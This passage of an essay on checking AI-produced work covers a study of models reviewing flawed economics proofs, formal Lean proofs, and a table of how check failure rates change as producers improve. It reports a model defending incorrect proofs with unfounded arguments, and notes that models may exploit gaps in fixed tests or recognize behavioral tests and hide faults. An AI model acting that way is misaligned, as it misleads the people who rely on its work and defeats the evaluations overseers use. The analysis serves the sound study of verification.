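A second model could help search for flaws, but if it reports none, the program may be safe or the model may have missed one. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tested AI models on published economics papers that contained mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 initially endorsed incorrect proofs and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments. For one 1985 paper, the models' first response was always that the proof was correct. The study concludes that AI makes an argument easier to check once someone has identified a possible flaw, but doesn't yet reliably replace the person who finds it.

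Whether work is easier to check than to produce often depends on what the producer hands over. Someone given only the product of two 100-digit primes may need a search like the one that factored RSA-200 to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. But the producer already knows the primes and could supply them, along with certificates that they are prime. Such evidence is usually much easier to produce with the work than to reconstruct later.

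Wei also proposes a "verifier's law," under which AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. If he is right, models will tend to become reliable fastest at tasks where readers could check the answers anyway. Reliability would improve most slowly on tasks like judging a drug target, where people have the fewest alternatives to trusting the model.

### Cheaper certificates

Better models also make certificates easier to produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 years of work. Hales reports that in September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof of the prime number theorem, but people had to help whenever the system got stuck. A year later, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

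Line counts exaggerate the progress, because AI-generated proofs can be much longer than necessary. People cut Math Inc.'s proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. These projects also translated proofs that mathematicians had already written, which is easier than finding new ones. But they still took much less time than earlier projects.

Checks are getting cheaper, which weakens the argument that they will stop being worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $50 review was worth paying for only if more than 6.25% of the work was wrong, but a 50-cent check that caught every error would be worth it if more than 0.05% was wrong. Tao told Live Science that making AI systems produce their output in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs.

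The translation gap between informal claims and formal statements remains, however, and many claims have no formal statement. Better models alone won't make clinical trials as quick as checking Lean proofs, because researchers still have to wait for patients' outcomes.

### How error rates change

For behavioral tests, a false acceptance means an unreliable model passes. In the other rows, it means a check accepts work when the claim about it is false.

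| Kind of check | False-acceptance rate as producers improve | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying factors | Stays fixed at zero, apart from arithmetic errors | A prime has no factors that would pass |
| Freivalds' check with the reader's own coin tosses | Stays within a fixed limit | The producer can't predict the tosses |
| A record that uses the Fiat–Shamir technique | Stays very low with enough rounds, but could rise sharply | A producer might find a weakness in the hash function |
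| A proof kernel without a complete correctness proof | Rises when producers find unknown bugs and falls when people fix them | Better models can search for bugs on behalf of either side |
| A verified proof checker | Stays fixed at zero for the formal statement, if the rest of the trusted base works | The correctness proof covers every submission |
| A fixed set of software tests | Often rises | Models may learn to exploit gaps in the tests |
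| Five random checks of a 40-claim report | Rises if faulty reports contain fewer false claims | A report with two false claims passes 76% of the time, and a report with one passes 87.5% of the time |
| Human review of an informal argument | Probably rises unless reviewers get better tools | Mistakes may become more convincing |
| Review by another model | Could rise or fall | Better reviewers catch more errors, but accurate models tend to share mistakes |
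| Tests of a model's behavior | May rise | Models get better at recognizing tests and may hide faults |
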